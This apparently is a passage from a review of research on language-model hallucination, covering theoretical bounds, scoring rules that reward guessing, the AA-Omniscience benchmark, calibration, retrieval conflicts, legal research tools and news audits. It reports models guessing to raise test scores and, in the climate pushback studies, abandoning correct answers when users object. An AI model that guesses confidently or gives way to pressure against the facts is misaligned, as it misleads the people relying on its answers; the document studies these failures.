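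Suppose, for example, that the probability of the i-th most common fact is proportional to i^(−1.1). The seen-once rate then falls by about a fifth each time the text grows tenfold, so a rate of 20% would drop to about 16% with ten times the text and 13% with a hundred times. The rate would fall faster if rare facts made up less of the text. Removing duplicate documents can also leave a fact with a single mention.

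The evidence for these predictions comes mostly from simulations. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns varied how much of a training set was new and found that hallucination changed as predicted. For real models, Kandpal and colleagues' document counts are also consistent with the predictions but don't test the formula. A proper test would require counting every statement of a fact in the training text and measuring calibration over facts rather than words. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the calibration measurement is computationally intractable for many models.

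### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", so the bound doesn't explain why finished assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model that guesses when unsure has a higher expected score than one that knows the same facts but abstains.

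Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than a reply containing a hallucination would get.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how evaluating models for accuracy could discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the change.

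Simple arithmetic shows that this scoring rewards guessing. The claim that it is the main reason assistants still hallucinate is empirical, and the experiment doesn't settle it. Preference training may also encourage guessing, as in the malaria example.

Kalai and colleagues propose to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. They choose a confidence threshold, t, and set the scores at 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

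p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms cancel, leaving p > t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the 2026 version gives the correct figure.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

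A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Stating the scores in the question matters because the right threshold depends on how the model is used. The 2026 paper points out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight a lift can carry. The rule works only if the model can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right.

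### Whether errors are inevitable

Despite the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, neither they nor Kalai and colleagues claim that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem applies to calibrated models that answer about as often as their training text does, and post-training can change both a model's calibration and how often it answers.

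Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much stronger claim, that every computable language model will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. Their proof adapts Cantor's argument that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the "true" answers so that the answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, the answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

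A small change to the argument makes every model wrong infinitely often. The true answer to each question sᵢ must now differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, so model h₅ is wrong about s₅ and every later question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents similar proofs and adds that using a second language model to correct the first can't remove all errors, since the argument applies to the second model too.

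The weakness of this argument is that the true answers are chosen after the models' answers are known. It proves that every model would be wrong under some possible set of true answers, but not that any model is wrong about the actual world. A model could in principle store a finite list of birthdays without error. The specific problems that Xu and colleagues identify as prone to hallucination are computational, such as listing every string of a given length or deciding whether a logical formula can be true, so they provide little evidence about recalling facts.

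*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the proofs but disputes their practical importance. A model that was wrong about every question longer than a million words and right about all the others would be wrong about infinitely many questions, but almost no user would ever see an error.

Abstention also weakens the claim. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses an established result about what computers can't calculate to show that a program forced to answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently expressive language must get some wrong. Letting the program abstain on every question removes the errors but makes it useless.

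Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's setting to ask whether a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If at most one unseen statement in 365 is true and the model can't tell which, a model with an innovation rate of 10% will on average make false statements at least 9.97% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training set is large enough, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate errors. Das and Srivastava show that errors will persist as long as the model keeps making new statements, though more text could make new statements less frequent.

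One test of the idea used very simple models that choose each word based on the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced text that wasn't in the training data, the more of its output judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether the text could be a review, not whether it was true.

The theory counts a statement as true only if it could come from the source of the training text. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for many other kinds of statement. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 17 < 124,398, which a model can safely state even if nobody has written it before.

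## Tests of whether models know what they do not know

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that rewards a model for declining to answer when its chance of being right falls below a threshold. The rule helps only if the model computes something that tracks that chance. Lindsey and colleagues found a signal for familiar names inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but most researchers measure confidence from a model's outputs.

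### Measuring confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the words of its answer. If it gives "Board" a probability of 0.8 and then "walk" a probability of 0.95, the probability of "Boardwalk" is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. This reflects confidence in the wording as well as the fact. A model may split its probability between "Kate Mulgrew" and "Katherine Mulgrew" even when no other actress is a likely answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

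Developers of commercial chatbots often keep these probabilities private, but anyone can ask a question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. If a chatbot gives the same date in eight of ten separate conversations, its confidence by this measure is 80%. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would count as very low confidence. However, a model can repeat the same mistake. Gemma 2 9B strongly favoured "BMW" as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, so repeated questions would mostly have produced the same wrong answer.

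A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This measure is the easiest to understand, but the model generates "90% sure" in the same way as any other text, and the number need not match its word probabilities or how consistently it answers.

Refusal is the coarsest measure, because a model either answers or declines, and it is the one users see most often. What a model says about its knowledge can conflict with how it answers. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. In another, it said it did not know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

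Whichever measure researchers use, they check its calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 20 are right. Accuracy matches confidence in the first group. In the second, accuracy is 50%, which is 20 points below confidence. That group makes up 40% of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. A low error isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

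### Early results on size and post-training

In the first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the format suited them. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer, then measured P(True), the probability it gave to that answer being true. These judgements also improved with scale. They improved further when the model could read several of its own answers before judging one of them, which let it see how far the answers agreed, as a researcher comparing them could.

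Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without seeing any proposed answer. The models did this well, but they were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. A developer who trains a model to decline trivia questions therefore can't assume that it will decline the right questions about medicine.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. Preference training rewards replies that people like, so it does much less than pre-training to keep the model's probabilities accurate.

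Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reported a more pessimistic result in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, the location and size of cities, science questions, and tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They worded each task in 15 ways and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions and gave plausible but wrong answers much more often than the early models did. According to OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*, a larger share of the replies that weren't correct were wrong rather than avoidant.

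Only some of the early models' avoidance was caution. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as avoidant if it failed to answer for any reason, including by going off topic. A base model that responds to one question by writing another would count as avoidant, so some of the later drop in avoidance came from models getting better at following instructions. The drop still matters to users, because an off-topic reply is easy to dismiss, whereas participants in a separate study often overlooked errors in the models' answers to difficult questions.

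Users could not protect themselves by asking only easy questions, either. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard questions. However, only the test about cities depends mainly on stored facts, and it also involves comparing distances and populations.

All 32 models date from 2023 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked the examples by hand, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

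### AA-Omniscience

The most detailed current evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, which compares models from different developers. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, rewrote or removed ambiguous ones, and checked that they were hard for leading models.

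In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain as declining. The model has no documents or tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies.

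If c, p, i and d are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined questions, and N is their total, then

accuracy = c/N

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + d)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/N

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and declined or gave a partial answer to the rest, not that 59% of all its answers are false.

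The index adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error, so under Kalai and colleagues' rule a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. But the prompt doesn't state this penalty, so a model that answers when it is 40% sure and one that waits until it is 90% sure could both be following the instruction reasonably. The hallucination rate therefore partly measures how cautious a developer has made its model, and a high rate doesn't prove that the model lacks any signal of its own uncertainty.

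In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. GPT-5 (at its high effort setting, which allows more thinking) and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer questions right, 36%, but had the best index, 4.8, because it made fewer errors. The top model also varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

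The questions are all in English and lean towards American and British sources. Because GPT-5 wrote them, their phrasing may also suit OpenAI's models.

### Size predicts accuracy better than caution

Among open-weight models, Jackson and colleagues found a clear link between size and accuracy, as in the other closed-book tests, but no consistent link between size and hallucination rate. Some small models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had a better index than models of similar or larger size.

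In a 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can store few of the facts tested, but it can learn to decline when it does not know the answer. Each obscure fact takes additional capacity to store, whereas declining requires only a rough signal that the question is unfamiliar and training to act on that signal.

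The rate can also change quickly between recent models from the largest developers. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the index and beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points. These figures imply that it answered about 53% of all questions correctly and about 40% wrongly, so it gave wrong answers to more than four-fifths of the questions it did not get right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, without a loss of accuracy.

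### The figures for late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the 51% for GPT-6 Astra and the 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, don't show that OpenAI's models got worse. Developers could have trained on the tenth of the original questions that the firm has published, but there is little sign that this distorted the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

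The table's rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rates for the two Gemini models from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from its October article on Gemini 4 Carbon. The last two columns show what each rate would mean for a user if every model answered half of the questions correctly.

| Model | Effort setting | Date (2026) | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Wrong share of answers given |
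|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% | 29.5 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% | 25 | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% | 5.5 | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% | 2 | 4% |

The last column uses a formula that leaves out partially correct answers. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, a model answers a share a of the questions correctly and a share (1 − a)h wrongly, so

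wrong share of answers = (1 − a)h / (a + (1 − a)h)

Asked 100 questions, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 50 right answers, 29.5 wrong ones and 20.5 refusals. Of the 79.5 answers, 37% would be wrong.

On questions easy enough for a model to get 90% right, a hallucination rate of 59% would make only 6% of the answers wrong. The rate could also differ on easier questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their comparisons to easier or harder question sets.

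A low rate doesn't guarantee that most answers are right, either. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% but an accuracy of only 16%. By the formula, about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, close to GPT-5's 56%, even though GPT-5's rate was 81%. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be right.

The rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly. If a later version correctly answers 30 of the questions the first declined and makes the same 10 errors, its rate is 10/20, or 50%, even though the share of its answers that are wrong has fallen from 17% to 11%.

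### The price of caution

A model can lower its error rate by declining more questions, but it will then also withhold some correct answers. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions and is 95% sure of its answer to 40 of them, 60% sure on 20, and 10% sure on the other 40. The table shows the average result for three confidence thresholds for answering.

| The model answers when it is | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers withheld | Wrong share of answers |
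|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any confidence | 54 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 46% |
| At least 50% sure | 50 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 17% |
| At least 75% sure | 38 | 2 | 60 | 16 | 5% |

The 50% threshold removes 36 errors and 4 right answers. Raising the threshold to 75% removes another 8 errors and 12 right answers. Measured accuracy falls from 54% to 38%, even though the weights are the same in every row.

The trade-off is visible among the leading models. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 68%. It got 22% of questions wrong, which left a net score (the new name for the index) of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, with about 37% declined or partly right.

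Fable 5.1 therefore gave about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. About 24% of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Gemini's. Fable would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. That might be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but probably not for someone looking up a drug dose. The comparison can't show how many right answers Gemini withheld, because the two models may also have stored different facts.

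Counting refusals as harmless also has a drawback, because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the 2025 results. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. Artificial Analysis now includes both accuracy and the avoidance of hallucinations in its overall ranking of models. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the total and the avoidance of hallucinations 5%. Developers therefore gain something from training a model to decline, whereas most older tests reward guessing.

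### Right answers dropped under pushback

AA-Omniscience presents each question once, but in a conversation the user can object to a right answer. Preference training may encourage the model to agree with the objection, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a test from a report that UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers in stages, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some models agreed that something other than carbon dioxide is mainly responsible for global warming.

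Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. These figures suggest that simple disagreement, with no evidence or claim to authority, was enough to overturn roughly a quarter of all the answers challenged.

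Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, because the models had just given the right answers and their weights had not changed. Weak reasoning about evidence probably explains only a few of them. The strongest models correctly judged whether evidence supported a scientific claim only 71% to 77% of the time. This could make them vulnerable to made-up evidence, but most of the changed answers came before the researchers had offered any.

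A model that never changed its answer would pass this test and still be a poor assistant, since users are sometimes right to object. A fuller test would also challenge wrong answers and compare how often the model changed right and wrong ones. If it changed both equally often, its willingness to change an answer would not indicate whether that answer was true.

The effect may also vary widely between models. Illingworth (2026) notes in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report does not give pushback results for each model separately, and describes a small trial of 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change and the same kinds of pressure as the report. None of the three chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini maintained throughout that the claims were false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling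 them false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. Three claims are too few to rank the products, but the results are a reason not to apply the 15-model average to any one chatbot.

Replying "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check an answer, because the model may change its answer in response to the doubt rather than the facts. Asking the same question in a new conversation avoids this pressure, but it won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

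## Experiments that give the model a search tool

A model can state a fact it never stored if a search tool supplies a page containing that fact. Search had already made LaMDA more accurate, along with the dialogue systems of Shuster and colleagues. Later researchers studied which questions search helps with and what a model does when a page contradicts the facts stored in its weights.

### Rare and popular subjects

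In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film or what city someone was born in. They generated the questions from Wikidata and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They tested ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3, both closed-book and with one paragraph that a retrieval program had picked from Wikipedia.

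In the closed-book test, larger models did better overall, but most of the gain came from popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and the best version of GPT-3 got 19%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since models often gave the most common answer to a type of question, such as "red" when asked about a colour. With retrieval, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the same 4,000 questions.

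The retrieved paragraph raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it also led the model to get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. GPT-3 answered 24% of all the questions correctly either way, 17% only with the paragraph, 10% only without it, and 49% neither way. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions GPT-3 got right only with it, but for only 14% of those it got right only without it.

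These figures help explain why retrieval could hurt on popular subjects. It fixed about 26% of GPT-3's wrong answers (17 out of 66) and spoiled about 29% of its right ones (10 out of 34). If those rates held for every group of questions, and a is the model's accuracy on a group without retrieval, then

change in accuracy = 0.26(1 − a) − 0.29a

This is positive only when a is below about 0.47. GPT-3 had few right answers to lose on obscure subjects and many on famous ones. The real rates must vary with popularity, and a better retrieval program would raise the break-even point.

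Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule called adaptive retrieval, in which the system searches only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each kind of question, using a sample of questions with known answers. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. It combined retrieved paragraphs with background paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote itself, which may have helped in the same way thinking did in Gekhman and colleagues' later experiments. With one of the retrieval programs, GPT-3 had to search for only 40% of the questions, while small models had to search for almost all of them.

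Page views measure how famous a subject is, not how well documented each fact about it is. Setting a separate threshold for each type of question only partly solves this, and it requires the system to identify the type of each question.

### When the page contradicts the weights

A page can also state a wrong answer. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They asked each question without a document, then with an extract containing the right answer, then with altered versions of that extract. To alter the extracts, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar or absurd ones.

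Correct extracts raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 94%. But when GPT-4o had answered correctly without an extract and was then given a wrong one, it adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. When the models had been wrong and the extract was right, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time, so Opus's lower rate with wrong extracts was not simply the result of ignoring documents.

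Models were less likely to adopt an extract's answer when it was far from their own or when they had been confident in their own. Each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the original answer lowered the chance that the model adopted the extract's answer by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. Wu and colleagues used this to choose between the answers given with and without the extract, by comparing the model's confidence in each relative to its usual confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicting cases rose from 62% to 75%, though it also rejected more correct extracts.

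These percentages come from a test full of planted errors, so they don't measure how often search misleads people in practice. The standard prompt also told the models to use the extract, which probably caused some of the switching. GPT-4 followed the extract less when a prompt invited it to use its own judgement.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) studied the same conflict in 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a request for the capital of Poland. The main test used 47,299 such pairings for 218 countries, and smaller tests covered facts such as authors and company founders.

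Larger models kept to the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53), partly because small models had memorised less. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't say who wrote the books even without a false statement in the prompt. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised capital was also given clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries, but this pattern disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Post-training had no consistent effect. It made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 give the memorised answer 21 points more often, and Qwen3 models 13 points less often.

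The wording of the question could matter more than any of these. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in the standard question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. Expanding the false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to adopt it, by a median of 19 points. This is worrying for web search, because a false web page resembles the fluent passage more than the bare sentence. However, Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without a chat format and allowed only ten tokens for an answer, which left no room for thinking, so the effects may be quite different in finished assistants.

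According to *Task Matters* (2025), a conflict between a document and the knowledge in the model's weights does little harm when the model only has to extract something from the text, but much more when the task requires knowledge, even if the instructions are explicit.

### The same models with and without search

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News reports in February 2026. They repeated the American and Canadian questions with search switched off. The models scored 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. Grok 4's score fell the most, from about 97% to 51%.

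The weights couldn't contain that day's reports, but a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, and many questions concerned new developments in familiar stories, where a model could make an informed guess. The options also helped the models that could search. On questions from a separate day, accuracy with search fell from 87% to about 71% when the models had to write the answer themselves.

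*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on facts that a model could have stored, using 2,104 closed-book questions and 1,884 questions that the models answered with a search tool. The two sets contain different questions, and many in the search set need several steps, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure how much search helped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

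| Model | Closed-book questions | Search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |

Across all 15 models, closed-book scores ranged from 16% to 76%, while scores with search ranged only from 60% to 84%. GPT-5 mini was 40 points behind GPT-5 on the closed-book questions and 10 points behind with search. A search tool apparently makes up for much of what a smaller model hasn't stored. But using the tool well is a separate skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the closed-book questions and thirteenth on the search questions, although all the models used the same search engine. Even Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 12% of the search questions it attempted.

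Scores on search tests can also include answers that the model remembered rather than found. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested 11 models on search questions designed to limit help from memory. The models scored lower than on older tests, and their ranking changed. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) has the same aim and uses 800 questions about facts that emerged after the models' training. Its developers plan to replace questions as they age.

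### Three ways for search to fail

A model with a search tool can still answer wrongly because the search misses the right page, the page is wrong, or the model misreports its contents. Most of the 1,497 errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified occurred because the search didn't find the right page. In 39% of the errors the search returned nothing useful, and in another 33% it returned a page on the same topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but models answered from English pages that gave 10% to 12%. Accuracy was 79% for the Hindi questions and at least 89% in each of the other five regional sets.

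Misreporting was less common. The model overrode the evidence in 8% of the errors, attached a fact to the wrong person or place in 4.5%, misread the right source in 3% and dropped an important qualifier in 1.5%. Many of the remaining errors were badly formatted answers. These shares are approximate because three language models classified the errors, and all three agreed on only 55% of them.

That classification has no category for a wrong page, because it judged answers against the BBC article. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) used an artificial internet to test what happens when a page is wrong. Accuracy collapsed in six leading models when a single plausible but false article appeared at the top of the search results. The models did little further searching, although they had unrestricted access to accurate pages. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) found that Google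 can also return contradictory pages, even for an unambiguous question.

### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found failures in three legal research tools that their makers had advertised as avoiding hallucination. The tools fetch documents before they answer. The researchers put 202 legal questions to them and graded the answers by hand. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

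The table gives the results in percent. The last three columns show how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations, and one hallucination could have several causes.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor retrieval | Inapplicable source | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 47 | 38 | 28 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 20 | 23 | 61 |
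| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 49 |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because many of its answers were incomplete. With incomplete answers excluded, the hallucination rates were about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI found a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. In another answer, it cited a real decision that was still in force, but relied on that decision's description of an older abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had since overturned. Westlaw's tool cited the right Supreme Court case on repaying fraudulent loans but stated the opposite of what the court decided. Errors like these are harder to spot than an invented case because the link leads to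 a real document.

Magesh and colleagues ran these tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a newer version of its tool. In the 2026 news study, which shares two researchers with the legal one, misreading the right source caused only 3% of the errors. Better models may partly explain this, but the answer to a news question is one stated detail, while a legal question often requires the tool to work out which of several rulings applies.

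### What the weights are still needed for

A model needs some knowledge to decide what to search for. One of the legal questions was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI fetched documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. Magesh and colleagues suggest that it had not identified the legal issue before it searched. This example shows how missing background can spoil a query, but not how often it does. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare models that use the same search tool and differ only in their stored knowledge.

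Evidence that stored knowledge helps a model judge sources is also indirect. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The tool appears to run on GPT-4, which very probably could have stated that rule if asked, so the error looks more like a failure to apply knowledge than a lack of it. *The Synthetic Web* shows that models judge sources badly, but it does not show whether more stored knowledge would help.

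A model can't rely on its weights to notice a false detail in a question about very recent events. When Suzgun and colleagues made one detail in each question false, the accuracy of four models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Grok 4 spotted only 59% of the false details but was the most accurate, because its searches often found the correct facts anyway. Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted 78% but answered only 46% of the questions correctly.

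The best evidence for a role of the weights concerns implausible results, since the models in *ClashEval* rejected more altered extracts the further these departed from their own answers. The check was unreliable. GPT-4o accepted an extract that gave the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 19.6 seconds, which would be faster than sound. (The test's official answer, about 49 seconds, is also impossible and has evidently lost its minutes.)

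Another question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When given an extract that put the dose at 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when the extract said 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Its stored knowledge was accurate enough for it to reject the tenfold error, but not to reject the smaller one or give the right dose.

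## Errors in real use and what they imply for deployment

The public uses finished products that combine a model with a search tool, hidden instructions and the developer's choices about when to decline. Since 2025, broadcasters, fact-checkers and consumer groups have audited these products by asking questions an ordinary user might ask and grading the replies. Court records and one large medical trial add evidence about what happens when people act on the answers.

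### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which could search the web. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the assistants and asked them to rely on their own broadcaster's reporting where possible.

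The journalists graded 2,709 replies and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of replies, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini's overall rate was 76%, about twice that of any other assistant, because 72% of its replies had significant sourcing problems. The rate of significant accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants.

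The rate of significant problems depended more on the question than on which product answered it. Of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll changed for weeks, while the number of host countries had been settled for years.

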